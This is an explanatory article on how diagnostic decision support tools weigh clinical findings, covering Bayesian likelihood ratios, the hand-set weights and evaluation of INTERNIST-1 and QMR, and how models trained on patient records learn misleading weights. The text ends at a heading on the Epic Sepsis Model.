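# Automated diagnosis from incomplete or wrongly weighted clinical findings: safety risks and clinician oversight

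## How does a diagnostic tool weigh clinical findings?

Medical diagnosis means deciding which disease explains what is wrong with a patient. A clinician starts from findings, which are single pieces of information such as a symptom, an examination sign, a test result or a fact from the patient's history, and lists the diseases that could have caused them. This list is called the differential diagnosis. Few findings are specific to one disease. A cough can come from pneumonia, bronchitis or a blood clot in the lung, so the clinician looks for further findings that make one of these more likely than the others.

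Diagnostic decision support tools (diagnostic tools, for short) are programs that do part of this reasoning. They take a patient's findings and return a ranked list of diseases, or a probability for a single disease. Experts wrote some of them by hand, others are statistical models trained on patient records, and the newest are language models (AI systems that are trained on text and answer in text), such as GPT, Claude and Gemini. In all of them, a finding's weight is how far it moves the answer towards or away from a diagnosis.

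### How often diagnosis goes wrong

Diagnosis often goes wrong even without software. According to the OECD's *The economics of diagnostic safety* (2025), up to 15% of diagnoses are inaccurate, delayed or wrong. The direct cost is 17.5% of health spending, which includes the cost of overdiagnosis, the detection of disease that would never have harmed the patient.

The most careful national estimate of harm to patients comes from the United States. *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues, 2023) estimated that 795,000 people a year die or become permanently disabled there because a clinician missed a dangerous disease or recognised it late. A little under half of these are deaths. The study multiplied the number of people who get each of 15 dangerous diseases in a year by the share of cases in which a missed or late diagnosis leads to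 serious harm, then scaled up the result to cover all other diseases. The estimate depends on the accuracy of these inputs, and the disease counts date from 2012 to 2014. It does not include overdiagnosis. The plausible range is 598,000 to 1,023,000, and more conservative assumptions lower the figure to 549,000.

A smaller and more recent study, *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* (Marx, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026), shows more clearly how clinicians mishandle findings. Two internists reviewed the records of 347 patients on Swiss medical wards and identified a diagnostic error in 52 (15%), of whom 43 were harmed. In 31 cases the team had ordered a needed test late or not at all, and in 27 it had weighed an examination finding badly. One patient arrived with a fever and a red, swollen leg with bleeding blisters, and the team diagnosed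 erysipelas, a skin infection. When the patient got worse overnight, the team suspected a clot in the lung. The patient had necrotising fasciitis, a fast-spreading infection of the deep tissue, and went to emergency surgery the next morning. The reviewers attributed the delay partly to the team misreading and underweighting an examination finding.

The 15% figure is uncertain. The two reviewers at first disagreed about 48 of the records, and after discussion they counted 32 of those as errors, so a single experienced reader might have missed most of the errors in the study. An American study with similar methods found 7%, and Marx and colleagues attribute the difference partly to their own broader definition of error. But a diagnostic tool also has to cope with tests that nobody ordered and findings that somebody misjudged, because clinicians supply most of its input.

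### The arithmetic

The rule for weighing a finding starts with the pre-test probability, which is the probability of the disease before the finding is taken into account. ("Test" here includes asking the patient a question.) If nothing else is known, this probability is how common the disease is among similar patients. The rule also uses the finding's sensitivity, which is the share of people with the disease who have the finding, and its specificity, which is the share of people without the disease who lack it.

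From these two numbers comes the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the finding is in people with the disease than in people without it. The absence of a finding is information too and has a ratio of its own:

- ratio if the finding is present = sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)
- ratio if the finding is absent = (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity

A ratio above 1 makes the disease more likely, a ratio below 1 makes it less likely, and a ratio of exactly 1 changes nothing. Bayes' rule then says how to update. Its simplest form uses odds, the probability of having the disease divided by the probability of not having it:

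- odds after the finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio

The probability of a disease after a finding depends on both the finding and how likely the disease was beforehand. In *Diagnostic tests performance indices*, Habibzadeh (2025) gives the example of a blood test for prostate cancer with a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 93%, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of about 10. For an 80-year-old man with urinary symptoms, whose pre-test probability Habibzadeh sets at 80%, a positive result raises the probability of cancer to 97%. For a 25-year-old with a pre-test probability of 0.5%, a positive result raises it to just under 5%.

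Sensitivity and specificity vary between groups of patients, although in theory they stay fixed. Habibzadeh cites a review of 23 meta-analyses in which specificity tended to be lower where the disease was more common, so a likelihood ratio from one hospital may be somewhat off in another.

Suppose a patient has a 10% pre-test probability of some disease, which is odds of 1 to 9, or 0.11. The patient has a finding with a likelihood ratio of 6, which raises the odds to 0.67 and the probability to 40%. The clinician then asks a question to which 86% of people with the disease would answer yes, against 29% of people without it. A yes therefore has a likelihood ratio of 3, and a no has a ratio of 0.2. If the answer is independent of the first finding, a yes raises the odds to 2 and the probability to 67%, while a no lowers the odds to 0.13 and the probability to about 12%.

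### Four faults

A tool can apply Bayes' rule correctly and still give a bad answer. The same patient illustrates the different ways this can happen.

| Fault | What happens | Tool's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing finding | Nobody asks the question, to which the patient would have said yes | 40% | 67%, had somebody asked |
| Missing finding read as absent | Nobody asks, and the tool enters a no | 12% | 40% on what is known |
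| Wrong weight | The tool gives the first finding a ratio of 12 in place of 6 | 57% | 40% |
| Finding counted twice | The second finding only repeats the first, and the tool multiplies by 3 anyway | 67% | 40% |

When a finding is merely missing, the 40% is correct for the findings that were entered. Leaving an unknown finding out of the calculation is the same as multiplying by 1, which is correct as long as the reason nobody asked about it is unrelated to the disease. The calculation doesn't need to change, but someone, or the tool itself, needs to ask about the missing finding.

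If a tool instead reads a missing finding as absent, it counts a lack of information as evidence. The patient in the example would have said yes, so the tool's odds are too low by a factor of 15. How far this mistake distorts the odds depends on the ratio for absence, which varies a great deal. *Correlation between clinicians-assigned weights to findings and their diagnostic odd ratio* (Soltani, Saeidifard and colleagues, 2016) lists the ratios for presence and absence of 18 findings in heart failure, taken from a 2005 review. A third heart sound, an extra beat heard through a stethoscope, multiplies the odds of heart failure by 11 when present and by 0.88 when absent, so recording "no third heart sound" when nobody listened lowers the odds only slightly. Breathlessness on exertion has a ratio of only 1.3 when present, since so many other conditions cause it, but 0.48 when absent. Entering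 "no" for a patient whom nobody asked therefore cuts the odds by more than half. For an enlarged heart on the chest X-ray, the ratio for absence is 0.33, so a tool that takes "no X-ray" for "normal X-ray" cuts the odds to a third.

Physicians gave findings the wrong weights long before computers did. Soltani and colleagues asked physicians at a heart failure symposium in Tehran to rank the 18 findings by comparing them in pairs, then checked that ranking against the findings' real diagnostic value. The two orders agreed fairly well overall (a rank correlation of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the physicians misjudged some individual findings. They ranked fluid in the air sacs of the lung first, though it came eighth by diagnostic value, and they ranked the third heart sound eighth when it should have been fourth. Within the history, examination and X-ray findings taken separately,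 the correlation was too weak to be statistically significant. This last result is weak evidence, because each group held only five to seven findings and only 75 of 200 physicians returned the questionnaire. Still, a tool whose weights come from expert opinion will contain similar misjudgments.

A wrong pre-test probability does the same kind of harm as a wrong weight. If the tool starts from 10% in a clinic where the true figure is 1%, findings that should raise the probability to about 6% will raise it to 40%.

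Counting a finding twice is the hardest of the four to see, because every single weight may be correct. Multiplying ratios is valid only if one finding does not make the other more likely, both among people who have the disease and among people who do not. *A Novel Bayesian General Medical Diagnostic Assistant Achieves Superior Accuracy* (Jones and Jones, 2022) gives the example of a clot in the lung. The clot causes cough and fainting by separate routes, so each counts in full. But it causes fainting and blue skin by the same route, obstructing the circulation when it is large enough, so a patient with one is likely to have the other and the second adds less. Similarly, if a chest X-ray shows that the left atrium of the heart is enlarged, an ultrasound scan showing the same enlargement adds only a little. A program that multiplies in both at full value becomes overconfident, which Jones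 and Jones note can lead to premature closure, or settling on a diagnosis before there is enough information to support it.

The second finding should get the ratio it has among patients who already have the first. In the example, this ratio would be 1 if the second finding only repeats the first, 3 if the two are independent, and usually something in between. But most studies test one finding at a time and don't report this ratio. There are also too many combinations of findings to fill in by hand. Ten yes-or-no findings already make 1,024 combinations for each disease, and Jones and Jones estimate that a general diagnostic program may need tens of thousands of findings. The simplest alternative is to assume that findings are independent, which *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* describes as a strong assumption.

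The wrong answers in the table all look plausible. A clinician who sees only 12% or 67% on the screen cannot tell which fault produced the number, so someone has to inspect the weights to find it. This matters more if the clinician is prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence.

### Where the weights sit

In hand-built programs, the weights are numbers that a person entered. Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits (1987), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, describe the two early designs. One chained if-then rules and accepted a conclusion once a numerical score passed a threshold. The other, used in INTERNIST-1, a program for general internal medicine, matched the patient against stored disease profiles and used three numbers for each finding: how often it occurs in the disease, how strongly it should raise suspicion of the disease, and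 how important it is clinically. Later programs often store probabilities and apply Bayes' rule to them. In all these programs, an expert can look up and dispute a weight, but cannot easily see how the weights behave together. Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits report that rules interacted in unforeseen ways, that new rules interfered with old ones, and that the profile-matching programs could not explain to a physician how they had reached a conclusion.

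In models trained on patient records, a training procedure adjusts the weights until the model's output fits the diagnoses of past patients. The simplest such model, logistic regression, keeps one number per finding and adds the numbers up. This is a form of Bayes' rule, since adding the logarithms of likelihood ratios is equivalent to multiplying the ratios, with the advantage that training takes some account of overlap between findings. An expert can still read the numbers, though each now depends on which other findings are in the model. A neural network is much harder to interpret, because it passes its input through layers of connections, often millions of them, and no single connection stands for a finding. In an image classifier, a network that takes an X-ray or a photograph of the skin, even the input contains no findings, only the brightness and colour of each point. Investigators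 can cover part of the picture and see whether the answer changes, which shows roughly which areas affect the answer but not why. The records themselves also cause problems. Jones and Jones list missing data and unreliable diagnostic labels, and observe that hospitals keep records to document care, get paid and limit legal risk, none of which requires a faithful description of a disease. Since such a model needs a value in every field, its builders also have to decide how to fill the blanks, and choosing "normal" builds in the second fault.

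The weight of a finding is hardest to determine in language models. Training on huge amounts of text sets billions of internal numbers, none of which is assigned to heart failure or a third heart sound. A finding's weight arises anew each time the model processes a case, and it can change with the wording, the order of the findings and the rest of the prompt. Because there is no form with fields, a typed case that omits the third heart sound looks the same whether the clinician listened and heard nothing or never listened, and the model may give a diagnosis without requesting clarification. A language model can be asked to explain its answer, but the explanation is also generated text and need not match the computation that produced the diagnosis. For many commercial models, outsiders cannot see the internal numbers.

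Testers can measure the weight a model gives a finding without inspecting the model's internals. They write a vignette (a written patient case), ask the model for a probability, change one finding and ask again. If the answer moves from 10% to 40%, the model has in effect given that finding a likelihood ratio of 6, which testers can compare with the published figure. The result applies to that finding in that case and wording, and a different vignette may give a different ratio.

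## What did the hand-set weights of INTERNIST-1 get wrong?

INTERNIST-1's builders wrote each finding's weights as whole numbers from 0 to 5, so readers can see how much a finding counts without testing the program on vignettes. The program dates from the early 1970s and physicians no longer use it, but its builders published the scoring rules, a complete disease profile and a list of its errors. Readers can therefore trace many wrong answers to the number or rule that produced them.

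Jack Myers, a physician at the University of Pittsburgh, began the project after he stepped down as head of medicine in 1970. He explains in *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR* that he did so because internal medicine had grown too large for one person to know, and because busy doctors who had all the relevant facts often failed to think of the right disease, particularly if it was rare. Harry Pople, a computer scientist, first wrote a program that reasoned from anatomy and the mechanisms of disease. Miller (2010) recalls in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* that the program's running time grew exponentially with the number of findings. The team gave it up for a much simpler design that adds points.

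### Three numbers

*INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) describes the program when it covered more than 500 diseases and about 3,550 findings. Each disease has a profile that lists the findings physicians have reported in patients with it and gives two numbers for each finding.

- **Evoking strength** (0 to 5) is how strongly the finding should make a physician consider this disease as its cause. At 0 the finding is too common to point anywhere, at 3 the disease is its most common cause, and at 5 no other disease produces it.
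- **Frequency** (1 to 5) is how often patients with the disease have the finding. A 1 means rarely, a 3 about half the time and a 5 practically always.

The third number, **import**, rates from 1 to 5 how important it is to explain a finding, regardless of the disease. Loss of appetite has an import of 1, and a massively enlarged spleen has an import of 5.

Someone writing a profile usually spent two to four weeks on it and read 50 to 250 articles. The team listed a finding only if two separate groups had reported it. The frequencies came from counting cases in those articles, but the evoking strengths came mainly from the judgement of Myers and other senior clinicians.

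The program turned the numbers into points as follows.

| Number | Finding present and in the profile (evoking strength) | Finding in the profile but known to be absent (frequency) | Finding present but not in the profile (import) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | | |
| 1 | +4 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | +10 | −4 | −6 |
| 3 | +20 | −7 | −10 |
| 4 | +40 | −15 | −20 |
| 5 | +80 | −30 | −40 |

A disease's score was the sum of these points. A finding that nobody had asked about added nothing, so the program did not treat unknown findings as absent. It kept them on a separate list and drew its questions from that list.

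### A score for alcoholic hepatitis

The published profile is for alcoholic hepatitis, liver inflammation caused by drinking. A patient with the following four findings would score 34 points. Recent alcohol intake has an evoking strength of 2 and earns 10 points. Jaundice, a yellowing of the skin, has an evoking strength of 1 and earns 4. Bilirubin (the pigment that causes jaundice) in the urine earns 10. A blood level of 120 to 400 for SGOT, a liver enzyme, also earns 10.

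Most patients with alcoholic hepatitis have a fever, so fever has a frequency of 4, but so many other diseases cause fever that its evoking strength is 0. If nobody has taken the patient's temperature, the score for alcoholic hepatitis stays at 34. Recording a fever raises it to 35, and recording no fever lowers it to 19. So a user who types "no fever" without checking takes 15 points off the diagnosis, more than the patient's drinking added.

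If the patient also has a massively enlarged spleen, which the profile doesn't list, the full import penalty of 40 applies and the score falls from 34 to −6. If the profile had listed the enlarged spleen with an evoking strength of 1, meaning that alcoholic hepatitis is a rare or unusual cause of it, the score would have been 38, which is 44 points higher.

### From a score to a diagnosis

A score of 38 means nothing by itself, because the program only compared diseases with one another. It scored every disease that could explain at least one finding and set aside those that scored far below the highest-scoring disease. It then had to decide which of the remaining diseases were alternatives to it, since a patient can have a liver disease and a joint disease at once.

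INTERNIST-1 treated two diseases as competitors if, together, they explained no more of the findings than one of them explained alone. In a patient with jaundice, bilirubin in the urine and a painful, swollen toe, alcoholic hepatitis explains the first two findings, and any other liver disease that explains the same two is a competitor. Gout explains only the toe. Hepatitis and gout together explain all three findings, so the program treated them as separate problems and allowed the patient to have both.

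If the leading diagnosis had no competitor, the program accepted it at once, however low its score. Otherwise, the leading diagnosis had to be at least 90 points ahead of its nearest competitor. The builders chose 90 because it is slightly more than the 80 points given for a finding that occurs in only one disease.

When the lead was too small, the program asked questions. If the runner-up was 46 to 89 points behind, it tried to confirm the leading disease by asking about findings highly specific to that disease. If five or more diseases were within 45 points, it tried to eliminate some by asking about findings that those diseases usually cause. If two to four were that close, it asked the questions that would spread their scores furthest apart. It asked all the useful questions about history and examination before asking about laboratory tests, and left expensive or dangerous tests until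 last.

INTERNIST-1 was right to ask about missing findings, but it handled questions the user could not answer less well. Miller and colleagues print a sample run on a woman with liver failure, for whom the user entered 50 findings as present and 15 as absent. The program first asked about her cholesterol, which the case report did not mention, so the user answered "not available" and the program moved on. After a few more questions, it concluded that she had chronic active hepatitis. Later it was close to diagnosing hepatic encephalopathy, a disturbance of the brain caused by liver failure, and asked for a spinal fluid result, but nobody had taken a sample. With no useful questions left, the program relaxed its criteria and made the diagnosis anyway. Its rules built in premature closure by requiring less evidence for a diagnosis when a test was unavailable.

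After each diagnosis, the program removed every finding that the diagnosis could explain. It then gave bonus points to diseases linked to that diagnosis and repeated the process on the remaining findings until only unimportant ones were left.

### The 1982 evaluation

Miller and colleagues tested the program on cases from the Massachusetts General Hospital that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published in 1969. These are hard cases, in which an invited expert (the discussant) reasons through the findings before a pathologist gives the diagnosis. The team reviewed 42 cases and kept the 19 in which the program had a profile for every major diagnosis. These 19 patients had a total of 43 major diagnoses.

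| | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital's clinicians | Discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and definite | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct but tentative | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Diagnoses of diseases the patient did not have | 11 | 13 | 13 |

INTERNIST-1 got 25 of the 43 diagnoses right, the hospital's clinicians got 28 and the discussants got 35. The gap between the program and the clinicians is small enough to be due to chance. The discussants were clearly better, but they were also bolder, making 11 definite diagnoses that were wrong, compared with 5 for the program.

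The choice of cases makes the program look better than it would in practice. Miller and colleagues estimated that it covered 70 to 75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. If a typical case has three such diagnoses, the chance that all three are covered is about 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 42%, which is close to the share of cases they kept. They left out the rest because the program cannot reach a diagnosis it has no profile for, which is reasonable for testing the scoring. But a physician doesn't know in advance whether a patient's disease is in the program. The builders concluded that INTERNIST-1 was not reliable enough for use with patients.

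### Errors in the profiles

Some of the program's errors came from the content of the profiles. Miller and colleagues list findings left out by accident and wrong values for all three kinds of number. Myers considered omissions particularly troublesome, since the program treats a finding missing from a disease's profile as one the disease never causes. This is similar to entering "no" for a question that nobody asked, but the mistake is made in writing the profile and affects every patient with that finding.

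After a wrong answer, the team looked for gaps in the profile, but they changed it only if published evidence supported the change. They did not adjust numbers to make test cases come out right. The method of writing profiles was also repeatable. Miller reports that clinicians at seven sites, working from the same 109 articles, wrote very similar profiles of an abscess beside the kidney, though any error in the articles would have affected all of their profiles.

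The frequency numbers that the team entered were good. Shwe, Middleton and colleagues (1991), in *Probabilistic Diagnosis Using a Reformulation of the INTERNIST-1/QMR Knowledge Base*, rebuilt the program on explicit probabilities and got from Miller a range of percentages for each frequency number. The comparison below uses the midpoints of those ranges to check the penalties against Bayes' rule. It assumes that hardly anyone without the disease has the finding, and it counts 20 points for each factor of ten in the odds, a value chosen here because it fits.

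| Frequency | Patients with the finding | Penalty in INTERNIST-1 | Penalty by Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 20% | 4 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 50% | 7 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 80% | 15 | 14.0 |
| 5 | 98.5% | 30 | 36.5 |

INTERNIST-1's weights are remarkably close to correct for a scale that physicians set by judgement. The penalties for uncommon findings are too harsh, but this matters only when a user records many of them as absent.

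The imports have weaker support. A physician on the rebuilding team estimated how likely each of 44 findings was to come from a significant disease, as opposed to a minor condition or a false-positive test. The import numbers explained only 41% of the variation in these estimates. This compares one physician's judgement with that of others, so it doesn't show who was wrong, but it does suggest that a penalty of 20 or 40 points often had little basis.

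The fixed vocabulary also caused errors by making normal results hard to enter. In *Probabilistic Diagnosis Using a Reformulation of the INTERNIST-1/QMR Knowledge Base*, the second part of the same study, Middleton, Shwe and colleagues found that INTERNIST-1 had no entry for "heart murmur". To record that a patient had none, a user would have had to mark more than 40 kinds of murmur as absent, one at a time. The researchers marked only one common kind as absent instead, so a disease whose profile didn't mention that kind lost no points.

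### Errors in the arithmetic

Most of the other recorded faults would remain even if every number were right. The clearest example is double counting. Suppose the patient with 34 points also has raised conjugated bilirubin in the blood, which has an evoking strength of 2 and brings the score to 44. People with this finding usually also have bilirubin in the urine, and bilirubin is what turns the skin yellow. These three findings add 24 of the 44 points, although they all reflect the same buildup of bilirubin in the body.

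Competing diseases list these findings with different strengths, so the duplicates don't cancel out, and the disease that most often causes raised bilirubin gets its advantage several times over. As Miller and colleagues observed, the program therefore favoured the most common explanation for a set of findings too strongly. They proposed adding an intermediate state, "abnormal bilirubin metabolism and transport", which would explain the related findings and pass a single weight on to the diseases that cause it. Charniak (1983), in *The Bayesian Basis of Common Sense Medical Diagnosis*, worked out the same idea in terms of probability and pointed out that it needs few extra numbers, since one for the state can cover many overlapping findings.

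Overlap also changes the meaning of the 90-point rule. At 20 points per factor of ten, a 90-point lead would make the leading diagnosis about 30,000 times as likely as the next one, which is far more certainty than a physician needs. When many of those points are duplicates, the real margin is much smaller, and nobody can tell from the score by how much. The same problem favored diseases that affect many organs, because their longer profiles gave more chances to add points. Eight findings with an evoking strength of 2 add as many points as one finding that occurs in no other disease. Myers's team dealt with this by splitting such diseases into parts, so that lupus of the kidney was compared only with other kidney diseases.

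A subtler problem is that it is unclear what probability an evoking strength represents. Charniak noted that the program's addition of points looks much like Bayes' rule in logarithms, but without the pre-test probabilities. In 1986 Heckerman and Miller, in *Towards a Better Understanding of the INTERNIST-1 Knowledge Base*, proposed two ways to read an evoking strength as a probability, one based on its definition and one on its use in the scoring, and described an experiment to test them. By definition, an evoking strength resembles the probability of the disease in a patient who has the finding, which already reflects how common the disease is. But adding up findings calls for likelihood ratios, which leave that out. If the evoking strengths match their definition, the total counts how common a disease is once for every finding instead of only once. Shwe and colleagues avoided this problem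 by replacing the evoking strengths with pre-test probabilities from the records of about 192,000 hospital patients, which they combined with the frequencies.

Heckerman and Shwe (2013), in *Diagnosis of Multiple Faults*, written in 1993, come closest to separating the effect of the weights from that of the design. They credit Heckerman and Miller with showing that the scoring in QMR, the successor to INTERNIST-1, is equivalent to applying Bayes' rule to each disease as if the others did not exist. They then ran three models on 20 difficult cases. All three used the same underlying probabilities, so any difference in their results had to come from how they combined those probabilities.

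In the first case, a patient with four diseases, the model that treats each disease separately gave 43 of its top 50 diseases a probability above 50%. A second model, in which a finding partly explained by one disease counts less towards the others, put five diseases above 50%. A third, which assumes the patient has only one disease, put none above 50%. The second model agreed best with the true diagnoses overall, but in three of the 20 cases it ranked the right disease 74th, 116th and 212th.

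INTERNIST-1's scores had the same flaw, but its grouping rule limited the damage by selecting only one diagnosis from each set of competing diagnoses.

### What the profiles could not express

The program could not represent how findings developed over time. Miller compares two patients. One has pain around the navel that moves to the lower right of the abdomen within hours, followed by fever, which is the usual course of appendicitis. The other has had pain in the lower right and fever for a long time and later develops pain around the navel, as can happen in Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the bowel. The entries for these two patients would differ only in having "abdomen pain acute" for one and "abdomen pain chronic" for the other.

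The program also could not reason about anatomy or severity. In one of the 19 test cases, something was pressing on the patient's stomach. The program could not tell a swollen pancreas from a mass in the liver, and it diagnosed liver cancer in a patient with pancreatitis. Two other failures happened because it could not represent how severe a problem was, in one case low blood potassium and in the other widespread inflammation of the blood vessels.

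INTERNIST-1's greatest weakness in the evaluation was attributing findings to the wrong cause, which it did six times. One patient had low potassium and hepatic encephalopathy. Low potassium can help bring on encephalopathy, so the program should have looked for a separate cause of the low potassium. But a disease profile lists the things that predispose a patient to the disease alongside the things the disease causes, without distinguishing them, so the program counted the low potassium as explained and dropped it. No change to the weight of low potassium would have prevented this, because the weight measures how strongly a finding and a disease are associated, not which one leads to the other.

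A wrong conclusion was also permanent. Findings attributed to it could no longer suggest other diseases, and the program could not withdraw a diagnosis when later evidence contradicted it. An error of a few points in an early score could therefore distort the whole session. Current language models also tend to commit to a diagnosis early, though no written rule makes them do so.

Pople set out to fix the design in a successor, CADUCEUS, which would include causes, time, anatomy and severity. The knowledge it required was hard to get because published case series rarely described how an illness unfolds or how its severity varies, and they had no common way of doing so. Myers, who had already spent about ten years on the existing profiles, said he did not have another "person-century" of work left in him.

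### QMR and the 1994 comparison

Miller and Myers took a different approach with Quick Medical Reference (QMR), which kept the INTERNIST-1 profiles and ran on an office computer. An INTERNIST-1 session took a physician 60 to 90 minutes, while QMR answered narrower questions in seconds and left the physician in charge of the reasoning. A user could enter fever, a heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and anaemia and get 135 ranked possibilities, with an infection of the heart valves at the top. A user could also name a suspected disease and see which of its expected findings were absent and which nobody had mentioned, information that a ranked list alone does not show.

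QMR went on sale in the early 1990s. Berner, Webster and colleagues (1994) tested it against three other commercial programs, Dxplain, Iliad and Meditel, in *Performance of Four Computer-Based Diagnostic Systems*. Ten expert clinicians wrote summaries of 105 difficult cases based on real patients, and each program produced a ranked list of diagnoses for every case. The programs gave the correct diagnosis in 52 to 71% of cases, and none was best on every measure. On average, they suggested fewer than half of the diagnoses that the experts considered reasonable, and only 19 to 37% of their suggestions were relevant. But each program also suggested about two diagnoses per case that the experts had not thought of but agreed were relevant.

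Those two extra diagnoses are roughly what Myers had wanted from a computer in 1970. But most of the entries in the programs' lists were irrelevant, and Berner and colleagues concluded that the programs were suitable only for physicians who could tell which diagnoses were relevant.

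## Why do models trained on patient records learn the wrong weights?

Myers and his colleagues spent about ten years writing disease profiles for INTERNIST-1. A model trained on patient records doesn't need such profiles because it learns its weights from what happened to past patients. But the records also reflect how clinicians treated those patients, which tests they ordered and what they wrote down. A weight can therefore describe the records correctly and still be misleading about disease.

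Most studies of these models report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model scores a random patient with the disease higher than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can have a high AUC even if all its probabilities are far too low.

### Treatment can hide a risk

In the mid-1990s, an American project set out to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the rest at home. This is forecasting rather than diagnosis, but the training works in the same way. One of the project's programs learned if-then rules from the records. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one of these rules was that patients with asthma were less likely to die from pneumonia than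 other patients.

Asthmatic patients with pneumonia did die less often than other pneumonia patients in the records, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment there worked well. Suppose pneumonia kills 10% of other patients and would kill 20% of asthmatic patients on an ordinary ward. If intensive care prevents three-quarters of the asthmatic patients' deaths, their recorded death rate is 5%, and the model learns that asthma halves the risk. If a hospital then used the model to decide whom to send home, it would deprive asthmatic patients of the treatment that made their risk look low.

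The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which had an AUC of 0.86 on one group of patients, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The team decided not to use the networks on patients because nobody could interpret their weights. It assumed that they had learned the asthma pattern too, and it knew several ways to remove that pattern, but it could not tell what else was wrong with them. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received more aggressive care and so appeared to be at low risk. The team instead chose logistic regression, which had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but whose weights a person could read and change.

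Caruana and colleagues later returned to the records of 14,199 of these patients with a more flexible model that people can still read. It draws a curve for each finding to show how much each value adds to the risk, then sums these contributions and those of ten pairs of findings. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression (0.843) and random forests (0.846), which combine many decision trees and are hard to read. The new model again learned the asthma pattern, and its curves also showed a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier and more aggressive care.

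An expert can repair such a model, though imperfectly, by deleting or redrawing the asthma term. Deleting it sets the weight to zero, which is still too low if asthma raises the risk. Redrawing it requires a weight from expert judgement, as INTERNIST-1's evoking strengths did, because the records can hardly supply one when so few asthmatic patients went without intensive care. Retraining the model without asthma may not help either, since the data also include wheezing and chronic lung disease, whose weights could reflect part of the same pattern.

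Testing the model on more patients from the same records would not have exposed the problem. According to Caruana's slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), the model scores better on such a test if it has learned these patterns. Caruana also calls the model a good one for health insurers, who need to know what will happen to patients under the usual care. A clinician deciding on treatment needs to know what would happen without that care.

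### A test order is a finding too

A test result is in the records only if somebody ordered the test, and clinicians order more tests for patients who worry them. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) measured how much the ordering alone reveals about a patient, using the records of 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals in 2005 and 2006. They checked how well each of 272 laboratory tests predicted whether a patient was alive three years later.

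For 233 of the 272 tests, whether a doctor had ordered the test was associated with the patient's survival, regardless of the result and after adjusting for age, sex and race. Patients with an order were more likely to die for 211 of these tests. They were less likely to die for the other 22, because doctors order some tests, such as cholesterol, mainly at routine check-ups.

The time a test was ordered predicted survival better than the result did for 118 of the 174 tests for which either was useful. For example, 85.4% of patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 a.m. were alive three years later, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 p.m. and 91.4% of those with an abnormally high count at 4 p.m. Doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night, so a normal result at that hour is a worse sign than an abnormal one in the afternoon.

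These models were deliberately simple and used one test at a time, so timing might matter less in a model that has all of a patient's findings. Agniel and colleagues regard timing as real information that can improve predictions, not as an error to remove. But it mostly reflects what clinicians already suspect. The doctor who ordered a blood count at 4 a.m. learns nothing from a model that raises the patient's risk because of the hour. The weight given to timing also becomes wrong if a hospital changes its routine, for instance by drawing blood from every patient before dawn.

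Restricting the training data to patients with complete records causes a different error. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Patients whom anaesthetists rated as severely ill had laboratory results on about five times as many days as the healthiest patients. A model trained only on well-documented patients therefore learns from an unusually sick group, so its pre-test probabilities are likely to be too high for everyone else.

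### Filling in the blanks

In the pneumonia records, a 0 could mean either that nobody had measured a value or that somebody had assumed it was normal. Heart rate was 0 for 91% of patients, and no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, was coded the same way. The model gave patients with a 0 for blood urea nitrogen a lower risk, and Caruana and colleagues take this as a sign that doctors had not ordered the test for patients who looked healthy.

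The table below applies the usual ways of handling a missing value to one imaginary patient. The score is the natural logarithm of the odds of death, so 0 means a 50% risk, −1 means 27% and −2.2 means 10%. The patient's other findings add up to −1. A high urea level adds 1 and a normal level subtracts 0.5. This patient's urea level is high, but nobody has measured it.

| Handling of the urea test | Points for urea | Total score | Risk of death |
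|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody does the test | +1.0 | 0 | 50% |
| The model fills in "normal" | −0.5 | −1.5 | 18% |
| The model averages over the possible results (imputation) | about 0 | −1.0 | 27% |
| The model has a weight for "not measured" (missingness indicator) | −0.3 | −1.3 | 21% |
| The model withholds the score | none | none | none |

Filling in "normal" for the missing test lowers the estimated risk from 27% to 18% without any evidence. Imputation estimates the missing value from the patient's other findings. Here they suggest a 27% chance that the level is high. Averaging the 50% risk for a high level and the 18% risk for a normal one, weighted by how likely each level is, gives a risk of 27%, the same as leaving the test out. This is right if the test is missing for reasons unrelated to the illness. But a program that fills in only the most likely value would choose "normal" and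 again estimate the risk at 18%.

A missingness indicator treats a blank as a finding. In this example, doctors in the training records tended to skip the test in healthier patients, so "not measured" lowers the estimated risk to 21%. That estimate is correct wherever doctors skip the test for the same reason. If the patient has just arrived and the laboratory has not had time to do the test, the lower estimate is falsely reassuring.

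Withholding the score is a form of abstention, which means declining to answer because there is too little information. It avoids false reassurance but also leaves clinicians without a warning. How much this matters depends on how many patients fall ill before the result arrives. Figures are available for a widely used sepsis model.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

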